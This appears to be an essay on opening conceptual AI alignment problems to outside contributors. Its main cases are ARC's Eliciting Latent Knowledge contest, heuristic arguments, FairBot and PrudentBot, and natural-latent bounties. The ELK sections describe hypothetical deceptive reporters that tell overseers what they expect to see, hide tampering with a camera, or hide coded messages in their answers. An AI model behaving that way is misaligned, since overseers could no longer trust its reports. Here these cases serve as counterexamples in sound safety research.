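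That is a reasonable answer for someone still looking for a definition, but it gives outsiders little to judge the work by. Altair's comparison with cosmology does not help them either, because cosmologists can test a theory against what telescopes show, even though they cannot rerun the Big Bang. Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter also cannot be studied by experiment, and complained that the field had persistently failed to connect its idealised models to real systems. A researcher in the field replied that the commenter had misunderstood the aim, which was to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

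One researcher in the discussion had predicted that language models, without any extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution, and he reported that they did. He called the link to agent foundations "very loose", but the prediction could have failed, so the result is the kind of evidence the critics were asking for. Tests like this can show that a definition of agency is wrong or does not apply to current systems, though they cannot show that it is right. Volunteers could run them before the theory is finished.

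Another commenter thought agents might be more like complex systems than like computation. Researchers can prove some things about complex systems, but often have to simulate or observe them to learn what they will do. If agents are similar, a good definition would settle fewer questions than Turing's did, and the field would need a steady supply of examples as well as theorems. Mathematicians often revise definitions in response to counterexamples, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos described. People can propose counterexamples in short public comments, provided that somebody has proposed a definition precise enough to test.

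## Whether eliciting latent knowledge has checkable steps

ARC's researchers also relied on counterexamples, but used them to test ways of training an AI model rather than to test definitions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes nine training strategies for ELK and how each could fail. Most of the counterexamples are only a few paragraphs long, and readers with a basic understanding of how neural networks learn can follow them.

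### The vault and its two reporters

The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and many mechanical parts, and an AI system operates the parts because the owners can't. The system includes a *predictor*, which uses the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches many sequences for one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

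Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good. Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid an arms race between the owners and their own security system. They argued that if the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because of a planted picture, its internal calculations must reflect the picture somehow, and the owners would like to be able to ask about the picture.

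To make this possible, the developers add a *reporter*, a second output of the same network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is to reward correct answers about scenes that people fully understand, such as ones in which a weak AI tampers clumsily with the camera. The developers then hope the reporter will keep answering correctly about scenes that nobody can check.

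Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* finds the relevant part of the predictor's model of the world and translates it into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

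Asked whether the diamond is still in the room, they would answer as follows:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect picture of the diamond | No | Yes |

The training scenes are all like the first two rows, so both reporters get the same score. If someone labels a training scene wrongly, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it copies the mistake.

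Christiano and colleagues also stated what would count as a solution. Given any model and the method used to train it, a strategy must produce a model that performs about as well, needs about as many resources to train and run, and answers questions without ever giving an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Developers can measure performance and resource use, but there is no agreed test for what a model "knows".

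### A round of the game

ARC treated the search for a strategy as a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker describes a possible situation, including how the predictor represents the world, and the builder says what an honest reporter would do in it. The breaker then describes a dishonest reporter that the strategy might produce instead. If the builder can show that this story is inconsistent or implausible, the breaker has to find another. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

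In most of these stories, the predictor and the humans both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. One variable might be whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a particular wire. Real neural networks are much messier, but ARC wanted a strategy that would work however the predictor reasoned, including in this simple case.

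In the basic strategy, the labels come from people who only watch. In one round, the builder therefore suggests that a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the observers, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer might check numbers 12, 17 and 90, find nothing wrong, and conclude that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong and is penalized, while the direct translator gets it right.

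The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a far more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter detects flaw 9 and performs perfectly in training. Later, the vault's AI tampers with the camera in a way that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the thorough observer would miss this, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe, and the builder loses the round.

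The builder's next idea is to have AI assistants teach the operator new science, so that the labels also cover facts like the one about transistors. The breaker answers that training a network to use a fact may take much less computation than explaining the fact to people. For example, predicting a protein's shape may take far less computation than explaining why it folds that way. ARC wanted a strategy that added little to the computation needed for training, so the predictor could still use facts that the operator could not learn within that limit.

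### What a counterexample checks

The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. The story about transistors meets these conditions if the model can talk sensibly about diamonds and rooms, the diamond is plainly gone, and the model could not have predicted the footage without taking the tampering into account.

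If a strategy is meant to work however the predictor reasons, one coherent counterexample refutes it. The participants in Polymath1 refuted their hyper-optimistic conjecture this way, with a single case involving four symbols. But they could write their case down and check it by counting, whereas ARC's breaker describes a model that nobody has built. The breaker's story shows only that nothing in the strategy prevents training from producing the dishonest reporter, not that training would produce it, so a strategy can lose the game and still work well in practice.

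Christiano and colleagues compared their informal stories to proofs that mathematicians leave informal because they expect to be able to fill in the details. The comparison is fair for the round about the 100 flaws, but less convincing for the idea of knowledge, which they could not define. They wrote that for now "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment", and argued that every strategy so far had failed so plainly that the definition hardly mattered.

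Some of the later refutations were less decisive. One strategy penalises reporters that use a lot of computation. This is meant to favour the direct translator, which can reuse what the predictor has already computed, over the human simulator, which has to reason through the scene as a person would. Christiano and colleagues thought this reasoning might take too little computation for the penalty to work, but they could not rule out a clever set of questions that would make it hard. Another strategy compares the reporter's answers across many scenes and penalises inconsistencies. They suspected that a dishonest reporter could learn to look consistent, but called their own argument "very far from watertight".

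Strangers could check at least some of the work. ARC invited questions, however basic, and received well over a hundred comments. One reader noticed that ARC had written "human simulator" where it meant "direct translator", and ARC corrected it. Another offered a simpler version of a counterexample, which required no tampering in the training data.

A third asked whether a counterexample would still count if somebody proved that training was exponentially unlikely to produce the dishonest reporter. ARC's researchers had written that a strategy must work no matter how unlikely the predictor's way of reasoning was, but this question was about chance in the training itself. The answer matters in practice because developers would be happy with a strategy that would almost certainly never fail. Because the rules leave this case open, they are less exact than those of a mathematical proof.

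### Whether refuted strategies add up

Each refutation described a situation that later strategies had to handle, and ARC collected nine of these situations for its contest. In one, a model may be able to predict what people will believe before it knows the truth. For instance, a robber tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to take the diamond. Once the camera is compromised, the model can predict that nobody will notice a theft, but not whether one will happen. If the developers reward the reporter for answering early, it may learn to say that the diamond is safe.

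The nine features form a module because people can test a new idea against them without rereading the arguments that produced them. In the discussion of the contest, one reader suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that humans understand. Someone replied that the argument about the effort of explaining science already covered this suggestion. The most accurate predictor might use concepts that people could not understand, in which case making it use human ones would reduce its accuracy.

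But the modules are mostly negative results. A Polymath8 participant who found a narrower pattern of numbers immediately lowered the bound, whereas refuting an ELK strategy mainly rules out an approach. Christiano and colleagues did think, though, that penalties for computation and for inconsistency might work better together than separately. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution existed at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent.

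One of the negative lessons has since been proved. In its advice to entrants, ARC suspected that better data would not be enough, and that a strategy would probably have to take account of the model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The intuition, as the table above shows, is that two reporters that behave identically throughout training get identical feedback.

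This is the best evidence that the game can produce results that others can build on. Anyone who accepts the definitions can check the proof without relying on ARC's judgement. But the theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't show that such strategies usually fail, and it isn't evidence against strategies that look inside the model.

Other researchers have made progress easier to measure by building models whose hidden knowledge they already know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduces 12 datasets and a set of language models trained to make systematic errors, so that researchers can look for the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, 2025) provides a public benchmark in which one language model, the auditor, tries to uncover another model's hidden knowledge. Tools for examining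 the second model's internals consistently helped the auditor, but less than having that model continue a text whose opening words the researchers had chosen.

These tests give ELK something like the falling bound in Polymath8, because everyone can see which method recovers more. But the hardest cases in ARC's game involve facts that no human knows, so researchers can't plant them in a model or check the answers. A high score is encouraging, but weak evidence that a method would have caught the attack that depended on the transistors.

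### The 2022 prize contest

ARC's contest is the closest thing to a Polymath experiment on a conceptual alignment problem. Entrants could win prizes without solving ELK. ARC promised $5,000 for any strategy that handled all the counterexamples on its list, so that breaking it would take a new one. It offered $50,000 for a sufficiently promising idea that ARC had not considered, or for one that took a new idea to break. If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, and later entries would have to handle that counterexample too.

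In the first round, 25 people submitted 30 proposals, and ARC awarded $70,000 to eight people, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours learning about the problem and writing his proposals, although he had never written machine-learning code. Dovetail's fellows needed far longer to learn the background in agent foundations.

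By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90 per cent of the proposals into families and gives counterexamples to each. The main ones were:

| Idea | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward varied answers | An honest reporter distinguishes situations that look the same on camera | A dishonest one can vary its answers at random |
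| Penalise reporters that would help someone predict human beliefs | A human simulator must contain a model of a person | It can scramble its workings so that nobody can extract the model |
| Reward answers that help another AI | Honest answers contain useful information | The reporter can hide a code in its answers |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | Small changes in the world should rarely change an honest answer much | The predictor's own representation may change suddenly |
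| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | The human simulator needs the footage, while the direct translator needs the facts behind it | It may take less information to work out what people will believe than what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state first | This may remove the details needed to reconstruct the footage | The best compression may keep only what a person would believe |
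| Use the reporter to alter the predictor's beliefs, then check the consequences | Changes to real beliefs should have sensible consequences | The reporter can treat a tiny change as a signal to tell a plausible story |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Each honest reporter should need only a small update | The predictor may start to represent the world in a completely new way |
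| Let the predictor delegate work to a model of human reasoning | It gets useful help by describing the situation honestly | It may get more help by inventing a situation |

The first two families earned only honourable mentions. Marks proposed the penalty for sudden changes. In the example, a robber covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond, and does so faster on each attempt. The camera records the screen going up on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened in both. The human simulator's answer changes from "the diamond is gone" on the ninth to "the diamond is safe" on the tenth, so the penalty should count against it.

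The counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the stored text but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would also change its answer suddenly. Entrants could try to define continuity so that it avoids this problem, but ARC had not found a definition that worked.

The first counterexample to rewarding answers that help another AI was a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words. Many entrants had anticipated this, and they restricted the possible answers or checked that the answers were consistent with each other. ARC then imagined a reporter that hides the code in its answers about things nobody can check from the footage, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Entrants could exclude questions about the Moon, but nobody can settle some other questions from the footage either, including whether anyone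 has tampered with the camera. ARC considered this assumption substantially more pessimistic than the first, and gave prizes to the proposals that had forced ARC to make it.

ARC acknowledged that these decisions involved many "fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. One difficulty was deciding whether a counterexample was new. Some proposals to limit what the reporter could read failed because of counterexamples that had exactly the same structure as an earlier one but were technically different. Participants in a Polymath project might also disagree about whether an idea is new, but that would not affect whether their proof is correct.

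Some entrants wanted more feedback. An anonymous entrant new to AI safety reported that ARC had sent a few comments on the entrant's experience of the problem, but none on the approach or analysis, and had not answered a follow-up message. The entrant had also struggled to work out which assumptions the contest allowed. Forum readers supplied some of the missing criticism. One pointed out that the entrant had reduced the vault to a few true-or-false variables, which left no pattern that a reporter could learn from simple scenes and apply to complicated ones. Another thought ARC's silence meant little because it had so many proposals to read.

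In Polymath1, a participant with a weak idea could get a reply from anyone reading. Entrants in ARC's contest sent their proposals to ARC as private documents, and ARC did most of the work of finding counterexamples. ARC encouraged people to post their own proposals but did not publish them all. One entrant asked whether to publish a proposal immediately, which would help others more, or wait until the deadline in case ARC preferred that for the contest.

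The private format probably wasted a lot of effort. ARC was pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the proposals, but they were more similar than it had expected, and it had already considered most of the approaches. In an open discussion, people could have seen that an idea had already been proposed and started from its counterexample. The proposals may also have been similar because of how ARC stated the problem, in which case more discussion would have helped less.

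One prizewinner tried to share credit in the spirit of Polymath. ARC had given four people retroactive prizes for ideas they proposed before the contest, and one of them estimated that, without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, they would have been half as likely to think of their idea. The winner divided the prize using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, but if it comes after the winner, it raises the chance of the idea from a half to one. The average is a quarter, so the winner asked ARC to give Viteri 25 per cent of the prize. Viteri later won $10,000 for a proposal of his own.

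The contest showed that outsiders could understand a conceptual alignment problem in a few days and make proposals that specialists took seriously. It is much weaker evidence about collaboration, because most of the outsiders worked separately. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, so the contest also gives little reason to think a larger crowd would have solved the problem.

### From ELK to heuristic arguments

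ARC next tried to make precise what it means to explain a network's behaviour. According to ARC's blog, the open problem of formalising the presumption of independence had become central to its approach to ELK. Presuming independence means treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Suppose two components of a network are each active half the time. We would first estimate that both are active at once a quarter of the time. If someone notices that the second component copies the first, the estimate rises to a half.

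A *heuristic argument* gives reasons of this kind for expecting something to be true, without proving it. In the vault, such an argument might say that the predictor usually expects to see a diamond because its calculations represent one in the room. If the predictor expects to see a diamond in a new scene but this explanation no longer works, the owners have reason to be suspicious. They can notice this without a reporter or a theory of what the model knows.

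Little of this research seems to come from the contest entries. Christiano and colleagues had already written that the owners needed to know why the footage looked normal, and had suggested comparing the reasons that made an honest and a dishonest reporter consistent. The clearest link is Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for his own proposal, shared another $5,000 with Holly Mandel, and later worked on this research at ARC. He may well have joined ARC without the contest.

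### The no-coincidence conjecture

In 2023, ARC turned one of the beliefs behind this work into a mathematical conjecture. The informal version is Gowers's principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Gowers had asked why mathematicians often feel confident about statements they can't prove. Most believe, for example, that every digit appears equally often in π. If 11 per cent of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect somebody to find an explanation.

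ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this to *reversible circuits*, which turn each string of bits into another string from which the original can be recovered. A circuit on strings of 3n bits has the surprising property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

When n is 3, the strings have nine bits, and 64 of them end in three zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these 64 would have a one-in-eight chance of producing an output that also ended in three zeros. If the 64 cases were independent, the chance that none would is (7/8)^64, or about one in 5,000. In general, the chance is roughly e^(−2^n), which is less than one in 10^444 when n is 10.

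Some circuits nevertheless have the property for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end into n ones, so it can never produce the forbidden output. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a structure that someone can point out briefly. More exactly, there is an algorithm V that receives a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time (no longer than some fixed power of the size of its input), and satisfies two conditions:

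- For every circuit with the property, there is some advice of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, and V checks it. If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, instead of 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That equation means, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think this is false, so they would expect the conjecture to be false too if it allowed no exceptions.

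ARC reached this version by refuting earlier ones. In the first, the supposedly surprising property was that an ordinary circuit outputs 1 on every input. But many deep random circuits give the same output on every input, so the property isn't surprising. V could also run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it always got a 1, without any explanation. In the second version, the property was that a circuit with 2n input bits and n output bits never outputs all zeros. This stopped V from relying on sampling, but ordinary random circuits still did not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits appear to solve both problems.

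This resembles the game ARC played with ELK, but outsiders can now play without asking ARC to judge their moves. If someone finds another trick that lets V succeed without explaining anything, any complexity theorist can confirm that it works. ARC said it would then revise the conjecture, since its interest is in the informal claim that surprising behaviour has an explanation. The formal statement could also be true or false for reasons unrelated to explanations, so someone still has to decide what a proof or disproof means for neural networks.

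Even a crowd that believed the conjecture might not be able to prove it. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. It would be more realistic to look for a particular V that seems to work. A disproof could matter more, because it might lead ARC to change direction and give up its belief that neural networks can be explained. In a note added to the forum version, *A computational no-coincidence principle* says ARC had not worked directly on the conjecture "for a while".

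*Heuristic explanations*, an overview of the research agenda, lists work by other people. John Dunbar wrote a paper that uses wide neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture, and David Matolcsi wrote an essay on obstacles in ARC's agenda.

### The work in 2026

ARC's main goal in 2026 is easier to measure. It is to estimate a network's outputs at least as well as random sampling does. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton calls the conjecture behind this goal the "matching sampling principle". It holds that for anything people can estimate by random sampling, there is an equally good method that uses the network's structure. ARC also has a version about averages over random networks of a given design, and much of its work tests this version on different quantities and designs.

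ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network made of successive layers, without running the network. For wide networks with random weights, the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. ARC published the code, so others can check the comparison.

Networks with random weights have learned nothing, though, so they have no latent knowledge to elicit. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests treating a trained network's weights as random draws from a more structured distribution, which would describe what training had changed. ARC is still working on this and acknowledges that its methods need to handle trained networks to be useful in practice.

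If they do, ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This would deal with a dangerous vault system without asking it any questions. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to the original problem of the diamond and the camera, is now marked "optional".

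## Alignment subproblems that have been handed to outsiders

ARC had to judge the ELK proposals itself because its rules left too much open for anyone else to judge them. In a few other cases, alignment theorists have turned part of a conceptual problem into a statement that outsiders could prove or refute without consulting them. An early example came from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

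### Programs that cooperate because of a proof

Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code before choosing. Game theorists have known since the 1980s that a program can safely cooperate with an exact copy of itself by comparing the opponent's code with its own and defecting unless they match. But two such programs defect against each other if their code differs even slightly. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another one and neither program ever finishes.

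In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It cooperates if it finds a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

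The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. A consistent system therefore can't prove that sentence for every P, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. When P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the sentence amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

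For two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof is short:

1. If A is provable, the second program will find a proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of each.
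4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. This follows from the programs' code, so the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The same argument does not work for defection, because FairBot defects only when it finds no proof. To predict defection, one would have to show that the axioms never prove that the other program cooperates. The axioms cannot prove this about themselves, since inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that the other program cooperates.

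Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages or somewhat different axioms. They also cooperate if they search only for proofs up to some maximum length, provided that limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources and applies it to this game.

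FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Paul Christiano, later of ARC, devised PrudentBot, which adds another test. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this test it needs an extra axiom stating that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, one PrudentBot could not prove that another would defect against such a program.

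| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against a rewritten version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares code | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

The idea took more than three years to become a paper. Patrick LaVictoire, who co-wrote it, traces FairBot to a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, and Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich. MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) recounts what happened next. Forum members were trying to formalise new decision theories, and early in 2012 Nisan Stiennon, a graduate student at Stanford, used one formalisation to prove cooperation. His work and Slepnev's encouraged LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, to try to formalise a different theory.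 LaVictoire's posts drew little response until he visited California that July and talked to people in person. In August Slepnev found a fatal flaw in the program LaVictoire had designed. LaVictoire repaired it in September but noticed in October that it failed his own test of optimality.

LaVictoire explained his program to the participants at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, both engineers at Google, wrote software to work out how any two programs of this kind would play. According to LaVictoire, nobody had found anything better than his earlier program until they had that software. Christiano found PrudentBot near the end of the workshop. Readers continued to find problems after LaVictoire posted a draft in June. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, found that one minor result was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected, and LaVictoire eventually cut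 it. In December, Benja Fallenstein noticed a gap in an argument about the whole class of programs and fixed it.

People with very different jobs collaborated on the paper. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a shorter version, lists six authors, only two of whom gave MIRI as their affiliation. They could work together partly because game theorists had already defined the game and logicians had already developed the tools. A reader could check the proof without caring about the decision theories that had inspired it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a machine learning paper, reuses the proof to show that when two FairBots play each other, neither owner would gain by switching to another program.

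The question of which program is best was harder to settle. For any program, someone can write an opponent that punishes it. For example, "TrollBot" cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with a program that always defects. A reader of LaVictoire's announcement found a subtler difficulty, a sequence of programs in which the first always cooperates. Each later program works out what its opponent would do against the program before it, and does the same. PrudentBot defects against the first program, so the second defects against PrudentBot, and so on through the sequence. A program that gave up an easy gain against one of the earlier programs could secure cooperation from all the later ones. Whether this counts against PrudentBot depends on which opponents it is likely to meet, and no theorem can settle that.

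*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains that MIRI's researchers also later moved from agents that look for proofs to agents that use logical induction, and lost the cooperation result. The theorem was still true, but they needed a new argument to get cooperation in the new setting.

### A 500-dollar conjecture

In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell offered cash for proofs of two conjectures about *natural latents*, summary variables that different observers would share. Their paper *Natural Latents* studies two agents that make the same predictions but use completely different internal variables, and when one agent can express its variables in terms of the other's.

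Suppose somebody secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Ann and Bob each draw a random number from 1 to 3, and if it lands tails, from 4 to 6. The variable "low or high" is a natural latent because Ann and Bob can each work it out from their own number, and because Ann's number gives no further information about Bob's once the variable is known.

In realistic cases, a variable meets these conditions only approximately. Suppose Ann and Bob each roll the same biased die 500 times. The exact bias explains everything their results have in common, and Ann's rolls alone give nearly as much information about it as both sets together. But 500 rolls are too few to determine the later decimal places. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a *stochastic* natural latent. If Ann and Bob could each determine it almost exactly from their own rolls, it would be a *deterministic* natural latent.

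Rounding the bias seems an easy way to get from one to the other. But if the rounding is too coarse, the rounded value no longer accounts for everything the two sets of rolls have in common. If it is too fine, Ann and Bob can't be sure of the value. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered 500 dollars for a proof that some variable always does well enough on both counts. In symbols, suppose Λ is a stochastic natural latent for the observations X and Y, with errors no larger than ε:

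- I(X; Y | Λ) ≤ ε
- I(Λ; Y | X) ≤ ε
- I(Λ; X | Y) ≤ ε

They wanted a proof that there is then a variable Γ with

- I(X; Y | Γ) ≤ Cε
- H(Γ | X) ≤ Cε
- H(Γ | Y) ≤ Cε

where C is a small constant such as 2 or 3. Here I(X; Y | Λ) is the information that X and Y still give about each other once Λ is known, and H(Γ | X) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains once X is known.

The deterministic definition is much simpler, but it might have excluded cases that matter. A proof would have let Wentworth and Lorell adopt it without that worry, so the answer would have been useful to them as well as the argument behind it. Outsiders needed only standard information theory to understand the question. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* re-proves one of Wentworth and Lorell's main theorems using information theory, as an exercise.

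The bounty thread resembled a small Polymath discussion. Readers restated the problem to check their understanding, then posted test cases and unfinished approaches, but nobody produced a proof. Wentworth replied with tricks that might help. He advised one reader against looking for a variable that is a function of the observations, and later admitted that the reader had probably been right.

### How readers found the error

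In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced that they had solved the problem themselves, after spending most of the previous four months on it. Their proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, relied on a lemma they had published in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The lemma concerns replacing Λ with a new variable sampled from the distribution of Λ given only one of the two observations. They believed they had shown that this multiplies the error by at most nine.

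Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had been about to try for the bounty as part of a Dovetail project. They studied the published proof instead, hoping to improve the bound, and after about 20 hours they found that the lemma was false. Wentworth and Lorell had first shrunk all the errors by making the relevant events very rare, then used an approximation that works when two probabilities are nearly equal. But if two probabilities are 1 per cent and 2 per cent, making both a hundred times smaller shrinks their difference but still leaves one twice as large as the other, so the approximation is no better.

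Gillen spent a full day trying to attribute the first counterexample to rounding errors in his code. Wentworth and Lorell, who had set the problem, had seen similar cases and dismissed them as numerical errors. Harwood and Gillen repeated the calculation with much higher precision, and the counterexample remained. With Lorell's help, they then strengthened it until the error could grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell posted updates under Gillen's comment as they checked the counterexample. By the third update, they thought the flaw was more than 80 per cent likely to be fatal to a large part of their theory.

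Harwood and Gillen did not win the bounty, but they showed that the people who posed the problem were wrong, and nobody had to weigh one side's judgement against the other's. ELK entrants rarely had that chance, because ARC decided which counterexamples counted.

Lorell's first repair, published that October in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the lemma that measures errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. He was not sure whether to adopt the new measure for everything else. One reader objected to picking a measure for its convenient properties, and thought people should use the Kullback–Leibler divergence when they want to know the loss from modeling something with the wrong probabilities. Another reader replied that they did want to know this here, since minds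 would tend to prefer models with a low loss. This disagreement about what counts as a small error was conceptual, and it arose only because somebody had checked a proof.

Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original conjecture. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), they reported that in all the cases they had searched, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They had also tried to prove the conjecture with just three candidates for Γ: a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y. A reader ended that attempt by commenting with a counterexample, in which X and Y are strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are unrelated. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but a constant leaves it out, and a copy of either string also includes that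 string's second half, which is unrelated to the other string.

The other bounty, from May 2025, was for a proof that any two observations have a variable containing approximately everything that both of them reveal. Grisha Pochuev has posted a counterexample to the version with a fixed constant. Ann sees a string of random bits, and Bob sees the same string, except that on rare occasions his copy is blank. Each bit is almost always visible to both, so the variable has to include every bit. But whenever Bob's copy is blank, he is missing all of them. The error therefore grows with the length of the string, so no fixed constant is large enough for every length.

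### Dividing the field on purpose

These problems all came out of research already under way. Other people have started with alignment as a whole and tried to divide it into parts that others could work on.

In August 2020 the host of an online discussion group asked LessWrong readers to suggest an alignment topic on which a small group could make conceptual progress if someone divided up the work. The host assumed that members could search the web, write programs and notice when they were confused. Readers posted six answers, four of them by Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of agents.

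Kosoy's answers were the most precise. One was about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be stable. She conjectured that if the players have limited memory and choose with a little randomness, only payoffs close to those of mutual cooperation survive. Members could each think of approaches, meet to choose the promising ones, and then divide up the lemmas. Others could search the literature or write simulations. This plan is reasonable for mathematicians but much less useful for people who can only program and use a search engine.

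The other answers needed less mathematics. A safety researcher at OpenAI suggested looking for small ways in which GPT-2, an early language model, failed to do what people wanted, then choosing one, measuring it and training the model to do better. Steve Byrnes proposed a role-playing exercise about the arrival of human-level AI, with members playing companies, armies and people who had befriended the AIs. It was meant to start conversations, so it had no target. A commenter suggested giving each member a different piece of a neural network to examine. Members could divide the labour in all these projects, but in all except the role play, somebody had already mostly decided what to ask.

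In 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues published a far more ambitious roadmap, based on a proposal called the Open Agency Architecture. People and AI systems would build a formal model of the world and find out which outcomes people want. AI systems would then use the model to plan before anyone acts. Different technical communities could pursue the roadmap's nine projects in parallel.

Some of these subproblems are easy to hand over. For example, Turan and colleagues favour making group decisions by Nash bargaining, which measures how much each person gains compared with having no agreement, and chooses the option where the product of those gains is largest. One of them had already written code for two people, and anyone who knew the mathematics could try to extend it to larger groups. Another project is to train language models to turn a plain description of a decision into a formal list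 of options. If a town has a budget b and a list of proposals, the options are all the ways of giving each proposal zero or more, with a total of at most b.

The world model is harder to divide. It has to represent physical processes at many scales, and Turan and colleagues thought this might require a new programming language. They did extract a precise question for mathematicians about how much of an existing theory of systems that change in discrete steps carries over to continuous time. But a complete answer would still leave most of the world model to build.

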